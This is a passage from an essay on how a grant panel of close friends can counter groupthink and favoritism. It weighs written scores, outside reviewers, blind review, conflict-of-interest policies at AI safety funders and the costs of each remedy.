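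A likely reason is that listeners can dismiss an objection when they know the speaker may not believe it. They may also feel they have heard the other side and needn't look further. However, these studies measured ideas and the search for information more directly than whether the final decision was correct. Among friends, an assigned role could also give a panelist with real doubts cover to voice them, which strangers wouldn't need. This has to be tested with actual friends.

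Nobody can order a colleague to disagree sincerely, but written scores make it easier to find those who do. The chair can ask whoever gave a popular application its lowest score to speak first. If all five scores are high, nobody on the panel dissents, and the panel would do better to ask someone outside.

### Outside reviewers and hidden names

Outside reviewers can catch mistakes that everyone on a panel shares. Aldag and Fuller list outside review among Janis's remedies, along with inviting experts to challenge the group, splitting it into subgroups and holding a "second-chance" meeting after a first agreement. Groupthink research contains little experimental evidence for outside review. Esser found only one laboratory study of isolation from outsiders, Moorhead and Montanari's survey of student teams. More isolated teams considered fewer alternatives and made poorer decisions, but they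 also consulted experts more often, contrary to Janis's prediction.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government funder, already uses outside review on a large scale. For one set of grants, it received more than 300 applications. Over 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, a separate expert panel assessed the shortlist, and the institute chose 20. For its Alignment Project, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, sent full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. A small circle of friends would find it hard to control either process, though reviewers from many institutions can still rely on the same mistaken method.

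Hiding applicants' names tackles favoritism more directly, but it also hides their records. The Alignment Project judged "team capability" as well as ideas, which reviewers can hardly do without knowing who is on the team. Hiding names is easier for MATS's extension, where reviewers have finished work to judge. In a small field, reviewers may still recognize a friend's project from its topic. A panel could first score proposals without names, then look at applicants' records.

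### What funders require when friends apply

Funders in the AI safety community generally manage personal ties instead of forbidding them. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires everyone who investigates grants to list relationships that could affect their work, including "family, romantic partners, close friends, providers of financial support, prior employers" and professional mentors. Staff must update the list at least once a year and should "err on the side of disclosure". Lawyers then recommend a response, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator. Coefficient Giving also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, a step its former director took after the 2017 OpenAI grant.

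Other rules show how hard it is to require distance between colleagues in a small field. *Request for Feedback* (2020) contains a draft policy for the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many AI safety grants. Under the draft, "relatively few conflicts should prevent a grant from being made", because the fund expected to support many people its members already knew. In return, the fund promised to be open about those ties. The *EA Forum moderator conflict of interest policy* (2025) calls the community "fairly densely connected". A moderator with a conflict may still give input while a colleague takes charge, but one whose partner or employer is involved should avoid "even the appearance of pressuring the result".

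*COI policies for grantmakers*, guidance from 2023, suggests that grantmakers should disclose when an applicant is a friend or housemate, but needn't always withdraw. It also suggests letting them share what they know about an applicant without voting. Its list of warning signs includes cases where it would feel "awkward to turn the person down". This is a useful test because that awkwardness might keep a friend silent, whatever the relationship is called.

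Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high. Advisers who disclosed this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. A grantmaker who has announced a friendship might also feel freer to praise the friend.

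Withdrawal also has a drawback, because people close to a project often understand it best. Danielle Li's 2017 study of grant review at the US National Institutes of Health found that reviewers were better informed and more biased about work in their own area, and that the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the bias. This supports letting a conflicted panelist answer factual questions. But Li studied closeness of research interests, not friendship, so her findings don't support letting a panelist vote on a best friend's grant.

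When panelists withdraw from judging their friends, the number of applications left with too few judges depends on how much their friendships overlap. Suppose each of five panelists is close to eight of the forty applicants. If their friendships are unrelated, only about two applications will have fewer than three panelists left to judge them. If all five have the same eight friends, nobody can judge those eight. A tightly knit field therefore needs panelists from outside the circle for its withdrawal rules to work.

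Having separate groups of evaluators can help close colleagues keep disagreeing. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main-track evaluators in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led MIRI, which had applied for funding. In an earlier round, evaluators with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an applicant but couldn't fund it. MIRI's recommended funding in 2025 totaled $1,607,000, with $46,000 from the main track and the rest from the freedom track. The figures don't show why the main track recommended so little, but they show that an applicant can still be funded when some evaluators can't support it.

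### Should work and social life be separate?

Some effective altruists want to go further and keep colleagues from becoming each other's whole social world. The argument became heated in early 2023, after the collapse of FTX and press reports of sexual misconduct in the movement. Critics said that personal ties distort grants and hiring, and that people outside the social scene miss opportunities. They also worried that someone who breaks up with a partner may also lose a home, friends and a comfortable place to work. One critic who had lived in several shared houses therefore advised people who work in effective altruism to date people outside the movement.

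Defenders replied that people who share unusual values will naturally befriend one another, and that friends can trust each other and speak honestly at work. They thought even gentle pressure against such relationships would make people lose friendships and partners they value. One defender doubted that dating was the main problem. At an ordinary startup where he had worked, friendships had biased management decisions more than romances.

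The most relevant evidence came from a defender who worked mostly for effective altruist clients and had friends and partners in the movement. This person found it hard to think clearly about the movement's ideas because leaving seemed to mean losing everything at once. It became easier once they realized that most of these friends would stay friends with someone who changed their mind. One account can't settle the dispute, but it suggests that people can disagree more freely if their friendships don't depend on agreement. Having some friends and job prospects elsewhere would probably also help.

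Critics and defenders disagree less than they seem to. Critics pointed out that many employers forbid managers to supervise their partners, and defenders mostly accepted such limits, which restrict decisions without forbidding relationships. The limits are harder to apply in a team of five. If an employee is dating the boss, a new supervisor for that employee may still report to the boss. An outside board member could handle the employee's pay and reviews instead. The case for strict rules about decisions is good, and the case for discouraging friendship is much weaker, especially since friends sometimes learn each other's real opinions more easily than strangers do.

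### What the remedies would cost the grant panel

Suppose the panel is the one of five old friends who have all read the forty applications. The times below are rough assumptions.

| Remedy | What the panel would do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written judgments | Spend five minutes on a score and a worry for each application | Time: more than three hours per panelist |
| Chair speaks last | Hear four opinions before the chair's | Expertise: a flaw that only the chair has noticed comes up late |
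| Sincere dissenter speaks first | Start with the lowest score on each popular application | Candor: panelists may raise their scores to avoid the job |
| Outside reviewers | Get two reviews of each of fifteen finalists | Time: 60 hours, at two hours per review |
| Withdrawal | Send a panelist out when a close friend's application comes up | Expertise: the panel loses a vote from someone who knows the work |
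| Second-chance meeting | Reconsider the ten choices a week later | Time: another meeting and a week's delay for applicants |

Almost any panel can use written judgments, a patient chair and withdrawal. Sixty hours of outside review would be excessive for ten grants of $5,000 each but small relative to ten grants of $1 million each. A panel with less time could send out only the applications for large grants on which all five friends agree, since a shared mistake there would be expensive and nobody on the panel is likely to catch it.

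The panel should also keep its first written scores. Two years later, someone could compare the scores from before and after the discussion with how the funded projects turned out, without knowing which set was which. If the first scores were consistently better, the friends would have reason to talk less before they vote.
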